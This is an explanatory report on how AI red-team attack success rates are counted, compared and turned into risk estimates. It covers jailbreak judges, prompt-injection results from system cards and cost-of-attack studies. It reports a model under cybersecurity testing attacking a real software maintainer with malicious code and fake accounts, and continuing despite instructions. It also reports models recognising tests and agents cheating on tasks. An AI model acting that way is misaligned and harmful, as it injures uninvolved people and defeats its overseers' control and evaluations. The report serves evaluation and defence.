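Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, studied what happens when an attack must pass the judge more than once to count as a success. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

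Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a jailbreak only if all of k verdicts are "harmful". If rⱼ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one, then:

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

A single safe verdict makes the product zero. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

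The judge's temperature had a larger effect, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. The introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section reports a fall of 54 points under the ten-verdict rule, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo. The fall makes more sense. At temperature 0, the judge gave the same verdict each time, so ten verdicts produced the same success rate as one. At temperature 1, its verdicts varied, and each extra verdict was another chance for a jailbreak to be rejected.

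Small variations in the judge's verdicts are enough to explain a drop of this size. If the judge called each of the original successes harmful 90% of the time, all ten verdicts would be "harmful" in only 35% of cases, which would reduce 86% to 30%. A majority vote would have kept nearly all of the original successes.

The evidence from Monteuuis and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that single verdicts overstate success. They compared Llama Guard's verdicts with one another rather than with human labels, and requiring ten harmful verdicts can only lower the success rate, whether the outputs it excludes are safe or harmful. The drop they found disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it came from the judge rather than from differences between the target's responses, and it does not show that the attacks were unreliable.

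The amount of data behind the results is also unclear. The results section mentions a set of 10 prompts, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, but an appendix gives the number as 1,000. With 10 prompts and the study's five random seeds, each rate would come from 50 runs. The 95% interval around PAIR's 80% rate would then be 67–89%, or wider if runs on the same prompt tend to have the same result.

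### One success or ten?

The consistency measure can also apply to attempts instead of verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues use it this way when generating attacks, accepting a prompt only if the judge flags all k separate responses to it. This raises a dispute about what should count as a successful attack. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. The table compares pᵏ with the chance of at least one success.

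| Per-attempt probability (p) | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90.4% |

Over many attempts, a prompt that works half the time will almost certainly count as a success if the rule requires only one success, and as a failure if the rule requires every attempt to succeed. Monteuuis and colleagues accept that the first rule suits an attacker who is satisfied with any success, but argue that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck.

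Both points are correct, but the nine failures before a success matter little to someone who wants dangerous information and can keep trying. Requiring consistency would hide most of the risk such a person poses, much as Larsen's majority labels hid rare compliance. The argument for counting one success is weaker if the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, or if the provider bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. Someone who plants an instruction in a single email that one agent will read once has only one attempt, so the relevant number is p itself.

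Consistency is more useful to the people who have to fix the problem. If a prompt works 90% of the time, a developer can reproduce the problem at once, and three unsuccessful attempts after a fix are good evidence that something has changed. A prompt that works 1% of the time would need about 300 unsuccessful attempts for similar evidence. A red team can serve both purposes by publishing how many times it tried each prompt and how many successes people confirmed. Readers can then estimate the result under either rule.

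## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Even with a perfect judge, a higher success rate does not always mean a better attack or a weaker system. Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims using an example in which attack A succeeds on 65% of the goals in a test and attack B on 40%. The first claim, that A succeeded more often in the test, is only a description. The second, that A would succeed more often on other goals of the same kind, is an inference that needs a large enough sample. The third, that A is the better attack, is an evaluation that also depends on what "better" means.

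Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates to comparing survival rates in a medical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors would still ask about side effects and cost before calling the new treatment superior. They would reject a trial that counted survival after two years for one group and after three years for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red teaming studies often make the same kind of mistake.

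### What a success rate estimates

A measured success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which statisticians call the estimand. To know what that probability is, readers need the threat model, a description of the attack that the test is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- The success criteria define exactly which responses to a request count as undesirable.
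- The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests attackers make, and how common each one is.
- The conditions cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target system.

In a real test, a judge stands in for the success criteria and a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals. Testers also need a counting rule that turns the results of many attempts into one result per goal.

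Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Collecting more data reduces random error but does not make the probabilities comparable or the measurements valid. A precise definition is not enough either, because a team could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

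### One success in 392 outputs

The developers of an attack called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They reported 31% for GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to each request, and concluded that their own attack was more effective.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. Its developers tried 49 settings and sampled eight outputs with each, for a total of 392 outputs per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising output for the judge to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this method gives only a modestly lower success rate than counting the attack as successful if any of the 392 outputs succeeds. GCG's developers spent 500 steps improving the string it adds to the request, then judged a single output.

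If each output has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. If all requests were equally vulnerable, an attack could succeed on 89% of them with a success rate of less than 0.6% per output. The two published figures therefore don't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the developers could have run a fairer test by trying 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces, one at each step, and counting the attack as successful if any of them worked.

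Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the decoding settings caused the high rate. In the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, they sampled 49 outputs per prompt with each of the 49 settings. Raising the temperature mostly had little effect on the average success rate of a single output, but it increased the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 outputs.

A higher temperature can raise the success rate over repeated attempts without changing the average success rate per attempt. Suppose that at a low temperature, one prompt succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, and that at a higher temperature, the rates are 38% and 2%. The average is 20% in both cases, but the expected share of prompts that succeed within 49 attempts rises from 50% to 81%, because the second prompt now has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Higher temperatures spread the chance of success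 across more prompts, so more of them succeed when each is tried repeatedly.

Simply repeating an unmodified prompt can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 attempts per goal but sending the unmodified prompts only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the unmodified prompts succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts 50 times each at temperature 2, 83% succeeded at least once. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

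The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% does not show which approach is better. The test conditions also matter, because chat website users usually can't set the temperature. Still, 50 plain repetitions are a much more demanding baseline than one, and Chouldechova and colleagues want developers of new jailbreaks to show that their methods beat the 50-repetition baseline.

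### Harmless prompts in a harm test

Some of the 160 prompts were harmless, so the 83% does not mean that Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests. One harmless prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chu and colleagues had written the prompts to break AI companies' usage policies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering many of them would not break any reasonable reading of those policies.

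Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts in that category would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Harmless prompts in a test can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, 30 of them harmless. Model A answers all the harmless prompts and five of the harmful ones, while model B refuses all the harmless prompts and answers ten of the harmful ones. The measured attack success rate is 35% for A and 10% for B, but A answered 7% of the harmful prompts and B answered 14%.

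The judge can also distort a comparison, because its errors may differ between systems, as shown above, or between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks with nonsensical strings may confuse a model into rambling, and that common judges sometimes mistake the rambling for a success. A judge that is accurate for plainly worded attacks can therefore make these attacks look more successful than they are.

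### When more attempts change the ranking

Even when two attack success rates are accurate, their ranking may hold only for the number of attempts at which they were measured. Feng and colleagues compared two of the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini that they had used to test their forecasting method, SABER. Randomly changing letters succeeded less often than adding generated suffixes with one attempt per request, but more often with 15.

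The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows if one works reliably on a few requests and the other works occasionally on many. If attack A always succeeds on 30% of requests and never on the rest, its success rate stays at 30% however many attempts are made. If each attempt with attack B has an independent 10% chance of success on any request, its success rate starts at 10%, overtakes A's on the fourth attempt and reaches 79% by the 15th. Attack A is therefore the greater threat to an agent that will read only one planted email, but B is more dangerous if a system allows unlimited retries.

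Models can swap places in the same way. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker in coding environments succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. When given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 24 against Opus 4.7. The difference of one scenario could easily be chance, but Opus 4.7's threefold advantage on a single attempt had disappeared.

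### Two Claude models in three settings

The system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 report tests of prompt injection in three settings, with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and ten in the browser tests.

| Setting and model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
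|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Browser, Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.08% | 0.77% |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

The models used extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting, except in the browser test of Opus 4.6 with safeguards.

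The tests changed between the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 system cards, so differences in attack success rates may not reflect only differences between the models. Opus 4.8 appears much more vulnerable to attacks than Opus 4.6 when coding and browsing, and less vulnerable when operating a computer. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker could no longer break Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6 and other past models. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new coding results with those in earlier cards. In the browser test of Opus 4.6, an automated attacker wrote ten injections for each of 389 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, professional red teamers developed new attacks in 129 environments that were more complex.

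The computer-use results may be comparable. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it would use the same attacker in all future reports, but the two cards share no model in this test, so their results can't confirm that it did. With only 14 test cases, the fall from 11 broken scenarios to seven could also be due to chance.

Both cards also include a Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use software tools, with 19 scenarios and up to 100 attempts. With extended thinking, the attack success rate was 21.7% for Opus 4.6 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Without it, the rates were 14.8% and 14.4%. This is the closest the cards come to a direct comparison, and it suggests that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.6 only with extended thinking. But Anthropic considers the benchmark's attacks too simple for current models and its results noisy.

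A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported a 63% success rate within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, while the corresponding figure in the Opus 4.6 card is 16.5%. The card's figure is for tests without extended thinking, uses corrected grading and covers only indirect injections.

Comparing settings within one card is no safer. The computer-use test of Opus 4.6 used a stronger attacker than the coding test, but VentureBeat described the results as the "same attack" failing in a coding environment and succeeding in a graphical interface. Anthropic and Gray Swan had introduced the stronger attacker because the original one had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the original attacker had a 0% success rate in both the computer-use and coding tests. For Opus 4.8, software produced the coding attacks and people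 produced the browser attacks, but VentureBeat wrote of moving "the same class of attack" from coding to a browser.

### What the safeguards change

For Opus 4.8, the ranking of the three settings by attack success rate depends on whether safeguards are on. The browser test had by far the highest share of successful attempts without safeguards (31.5%) but the lowest with them (0.5%). A company that deploys the model with safeguards would learn little about its own exposure from the 31.5% figure, and the 0.5% figure would mislead a developer who builds a browser agent without them.

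In the computer-use test, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts but seemed to increase the share of broken scenarios, from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic traced the increase to a single scenario, in which no attempts succeeded without safeguards and one in 200 succeeded with them. With 14 scenarios in the test, each one changes the share by about seven percentage points. If the 14 were a random sample of similar tasks, the Wilson interval for the 50% figure would be 27% to 73%.

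A safeguard with a lower attack success rate is not always better overall. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from one to three out of 389, according to the system card. But the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. Choosing between the two versions requires weighing protection against the disruption false alarms cause, as with side effects in the medical example.

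Anthropic later ran newer models through the browser test it had used for Opus 4.8. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. These rates are much easier to compare because the attacks, environments and counting rule are the same.

With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result. Opus 4.8 without extended thinking also had a 0% success rate with safeguards on, so by the same standard it had already solved the problem. With no successes in 129 environments, the 95% upper bound on the share of environments that ten such attempts would break is 2.3%. The red teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test may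 also miss weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

That origin also affects the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but an attack chosen because it works on one model often works less well on another. Some of the apparent improvement may come from this selection.

### Figures from different developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar problem because attacking models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. To check whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

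The same card reports two different results for indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, an attack success rate of 0.21%. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the success rate was 8.5%. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule, because OpenAI's figure averages over single queries while Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts. But 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would give only about 3.1%, so the attacks or scenarios must also differ.

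The choice of test also affects how much progress OpenAI appears to have made since GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a 3.77% success rate for OpenAI's indirect attacks on that model, so Astra's rate is 18 times lower. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Assuming all scenarios are equally vulnerable, this means the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 3.5. Training against GPT-Red, which also supplies the attacks in OpenAI's own test, may explain why the improvement looks larger there.

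GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate, 20.0%, in the July test described earlier, but that test used an older and smaller Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI says its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model, and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable because datasets and graders change.

The September test of Claude Fable 5.1, in which the success rate was 1.0%, is a closer match to OpenAI's test of Astra. Both tests used Gray Swan benchmarks of almost the same size, the same number of attempts and active safeguards. The gap between 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% is good evidence that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards resisted these attacks better. It does not show that the underlying model is more robust, since the safeguards may account for much of the difference.

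An unequal comparison can still be informative if the model that did better was at a disadvantage. In a one-week contest run by Gray Swan, Anthropic entered its Claude models without their product safeguards, while other developers' models ran as they do in production, possibly with safeguards. Opus 4.8 still had a lower attack success rate than comparable models from other developers. Adding its safeguards would probably have widened the gap.

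### What Gray Swan's tracker counts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lets readers compare many developers' models on the same benchmarks. In December 2026 it covered 54 models in each of its chemical and biological misuse tests. These tests measure the chance that one attempt, either a single message or a longer conversation, gets past a model's safeguards. Another test of 20 models measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

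| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

It makes sense to compare models within a column, but not to compare a misuse rate with a cheating rate. The misuse tests involve an attacker, who in practice could try again after a failure. The cheating test has no attacker, so its rate describes what could happen to a user who gives an agent ordinary work.

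The cheating rate is also an average over 25 scenarios, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23.

In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts each message from a participant as an attempt. In November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Under this method, one success in a ten-message conversation is a rate of 10%, whereas a test that counts the whole conversation as one attempt would record 100%. The rate for the same competition is 26% when measured as the share of participants who broke a model at least once.

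### What a report should state

Many studies leave readers unable to make these checks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Others can rarely correct a comparison afterwards unless the testers logged their results in great detail. A report that gives a success rate should state:

- the version of the model, with its reasoning and decoding settings and the date of the test
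- the safeguards that were active, for every system in the comparison
- the goals, including how many there were, where they came from and why meeting them would be harmful
- the number of attempts at each goal, and whether an attempt is a message, a conversation or a complete agent run
- the counting rule, including whether the rate is a share of attempts or of goals, and whether it leaves out attacks that the agent never encountered
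- the attacker's effort, including time or computing power, any access to the target's replies, and the models used for practice
- the judge, its definition of success, and its error rates for each system and type of attack
- an interval for each rate and for the difference between rates, based on the number of independent goals

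## How does a success rate become an estimate of risk?

A success rate measures how often attacks succeed. Risk also depends on how many people attack, how many attempts each gets, whether anyone stops them in time, and how much harm follows. A 10% success rate may matter little for a museum's chatbot, while 0.1% may be unacceptable for an agent that can make bank transfers.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 uses nearly the same definition. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, are expected to estimate both for each systemic risk. They may give the estimate as a number, a range or a rating such as "moderate". Under NIST's framework, organisations may also use numbers or words, and should document any risks they cannot measure. Neither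 the code nor the framework has a formula for turning an attack success rate into a risk estimate, so testers have to work one out for each system.

### From a finding to a frequency

Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant built on GPT-4, dozens of the company's experts spent hundreds of hours looking for ways it could fail. They tested both the model and the whole search product. Microsoft used their findings to decide which risks to measure systematically, and built safeguards against those risks before the launch.

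Going from a finding to a frequency takes four steps:

1. Define the failure precisely enough that two judges would usually agree on whether it happened.
2. Collect cases that resemble the situations the system will meet.
3. Run each case several times.
4. Average the results, weighting each kind of case by its share of real use.

If wᵢ is the share of real use that a kind of case makes up and pᵢ is its failure rate, the last step is:

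Prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Suppose an airline's chatbot promises refunds the airline does not owe, and a red team finds that it does so in 6% of conversations about cancelled flights and 0.1% of all others. A test with equal numbers of both kinds gives a failure rate of 3.05%. If only 2% of real conversations are about cancelled flights, the prevalence is 0.22%, a fourteenth of the test result. During a strike, half of all conversations may be about cancelled flights, and the test result would then be about right.

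### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing on cybersecurity challenges took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. If both counts cover the same set of runs, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% in the other 79 runs, so the overall rate of 8% is a poor estimate for either group.

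The rate also depends on the definition of failure. The most severe behaviour, a supply-chain attack, occurred in one of the 43 runs (2%). In that run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Even the 21% rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11–35%.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at UK AISI with a simulated internet. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

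These are conditional rates, which measure how often the model carries on once it is about to attack. They help to identify what would stop it, but they don't measure how often it gets that far. Asking Mythos 5 about the attack would not have been a good substitute for observing what it did, because it often answered that the attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway when it resumed the task.

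Järviniemi and colleagues measured prevalence using 100 varied scenarios, which software wrote and then simulated. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs per scenario | Runs with an attempted delivery |
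|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0% |

The behaviour therefore recurred, but 60% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers in ordinary use. Every scenario began with a frustrated attempt at a hacking challenge, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity filters. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to know how much ordinary use resembles these scenarios.

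Zero attacks in 100 scenarios still leaves an upper bound of about 3% on the average attack rate in similar scenarios, if each scenario counts as one observation. The two models' zeros also have different implications. When Opus 5.5 held back, the explanation in its written reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. For GPT-5.5, the explanation was mostly practical obstacles, so its rate could rise where attacking is easier.

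Some models also suspected that the situation was artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might attack less often when it believes the targets are real. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, while Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising such tests.

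Developers can also look for failures in records of past use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had left out, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found no others as serious, so the rate for all four cases was one per 120 million transcripts. This rate is far lower almost entirely because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate therefore counts only the runs in which the failure could have happened.

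### A chain from attempts to harm

Once testers have a frequency, they can combine it with the other inputs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four quantities to estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack:

Expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, then multiply the chances of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Small increases at each step therefore compound. If an attack has three steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 21.6% of the time.

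Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and compared the damage with and without AI. They assumed that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous capabilities, having either bypassed its safeguards or altered an open model. A red team's success rate could replace part of that assumption with a measurement.

The next example uses a similar chain, and all its numbers are invented. A company's agent reads incoming email and pays invoices. Attackers send it emails with hidden instructions to pay them, and each attacker stops after one success. Finance staff catch some of the false payments in time.

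| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Attempts per attacker (k) | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Success probability per attempt (p) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 0.4% | 5.8% | 60% |
| False payments per year | 0.02 | 2.9 | 298 |
| Share that nobody stops | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Completed thefts per year | 0.003 | 0.87 | 179 |
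| Loss per theft | $10,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $30 | $44,000 | $45 million |

The outer columns are far apart because one uses the low value for every input and the other uses the high value for every input, and both combinations are very unlikely. Murray and colleagues instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input at random, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If the low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of independent log-normal distributions, about 90% of the results fall between $1,400 and a little over $1 million.

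To find out which input matters most, the company can change one at a time and keep the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Expected loss at its low value | Expected loss at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | $4,400 | $437,000 | 100 |
| Loss per theft | $8,700 | $219,000 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker | $9,000 | $195,000 | 22 |
| Success probability per attempt | $15,000 | $124,000 | 8 |
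| Share that nobody stops | $22,000 | $87,000 | 4 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers, which a red team can't measure. More testing would narrow the range for p, but even knowing p exactly wouldn't remove that uncertainty. The company might learn more by counting the suspicious emails it already receives. In another system, a different input could contribute the most uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that no single one of their four quantities was the main reason for the added risk from AI in all nine scenarios.

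### Fewer attempts

Even if a provider cannot lower p, it can lower the number of attempts by banning the attacker, which ends the series, or by limiting the rate of requests. A limit of ten requests per hour, for example, slows attackers down and gives the provider more time to notice the attack and fix the weakness, but it does not stop a patient attacker.

Suppose that a provider bans a user with probability b after each failed attempt. Every attempt then has three possible results: success, with probability p; failure and a ban, with probability (1 − p) × b; or failure without a ban, after which the user tries again. Only a success or a ban ends the series, so the chance that it ends in success is:

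p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b]

Gray Swan reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse fail in 1.4% of attempts. The table applies invented ban rates to that figure, as if every attempt had the same chance of success.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 50% |
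| 50% | 2.8% | 24% |

Without bans, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Bans help a great deal if attackers have only one account each, and much less if they can easily open more. A provider that relies on bans in a risk estimate therefore needs to measure how quickly it catches attackers and how many of them return. Stricter bans also lock out more innocent users.

### A rare success can matter more

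The five malicious tasks in CAISI's hijacking test, described above, differed in their consequences as well as in how often they succeeded. The agent seldom obeyed the instruction to steal files, but CAISI argues that developers should still take this risk seriously because the damage would be great. The agent often obeyed the instruction to run a malicious script, which is also serious because an attacker who can run programs on a user's computer can launch many other attacks.

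An average success rate gives all tasks the same weight. Suppose that one attack makes an agent send a nearly harmless email in 90% of attempts, causing $20 of harm each time it succeeds, and another makes it leak and delete files in 10% of attempts, causing $50,000 of harm each time. The expected harm per attempt is $18 for the email and $5,000 for the files. A fix that stops only the email would lower the average success rate from 50% to 5% but would reduce the total expected harm by less than 1%.

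Expected harm is an incomplete measure of risk when the worst outcomes are catastrophic. A certain loss of $1 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but a company might survive only the first. For severe harms, an estimate should also include the chance that losses exceed some limit.

Many harms have no obvious price, so developers often grade their severity instead. Graders may disagree about what counts as severe, and their judgments can have major consequences. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported that jailbreaks a UK agency had found for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seemed no less severe than those that had led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable model.

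Anthropic says that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four qualities:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which it works.
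- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily attackers can find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the risk chain. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is at level 0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if a weakness will take a long time to fix, but they cannot lower it.

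A jailbreak's severity can change even when the model does not, so a severity rating needs a date, just as a success rate needs a model version. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today its capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

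The draft scale grades a technique, but how serious an output is also depends on the request. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI scores the request and the response separately. Graders score the request before they read the response, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then judge how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

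### What it costs to break a model

The cost of an attack affects how many people will try it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated this cost for four models. The researchers assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining known techniques and chose another 500 with guidance from experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

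| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds for this kind of search, because a test that finds no universal jailbreak cannot rule out a rare one. They are not lower bounds for every attacker, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Such attacks have broken models that resisted fixed ones. Expertise also made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of expert-guided jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of random ones.

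The automated judge may also have made some models look harder to break. In a check against human labels, it missed 34% of the successful responses about biology. If that rate held for every jailbreak, one that always worked would appear to work only 66% of the time, which is too low to count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but found no sign that this changed the comparison between models.

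The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that they are not market prices. They also cover only the search for a universal jailbreak, which others can reuse once it is found. A $14,000 search costs $14 per use if the jailbreak works 1,000 times before the developer blocks it. The $14,000 might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group.

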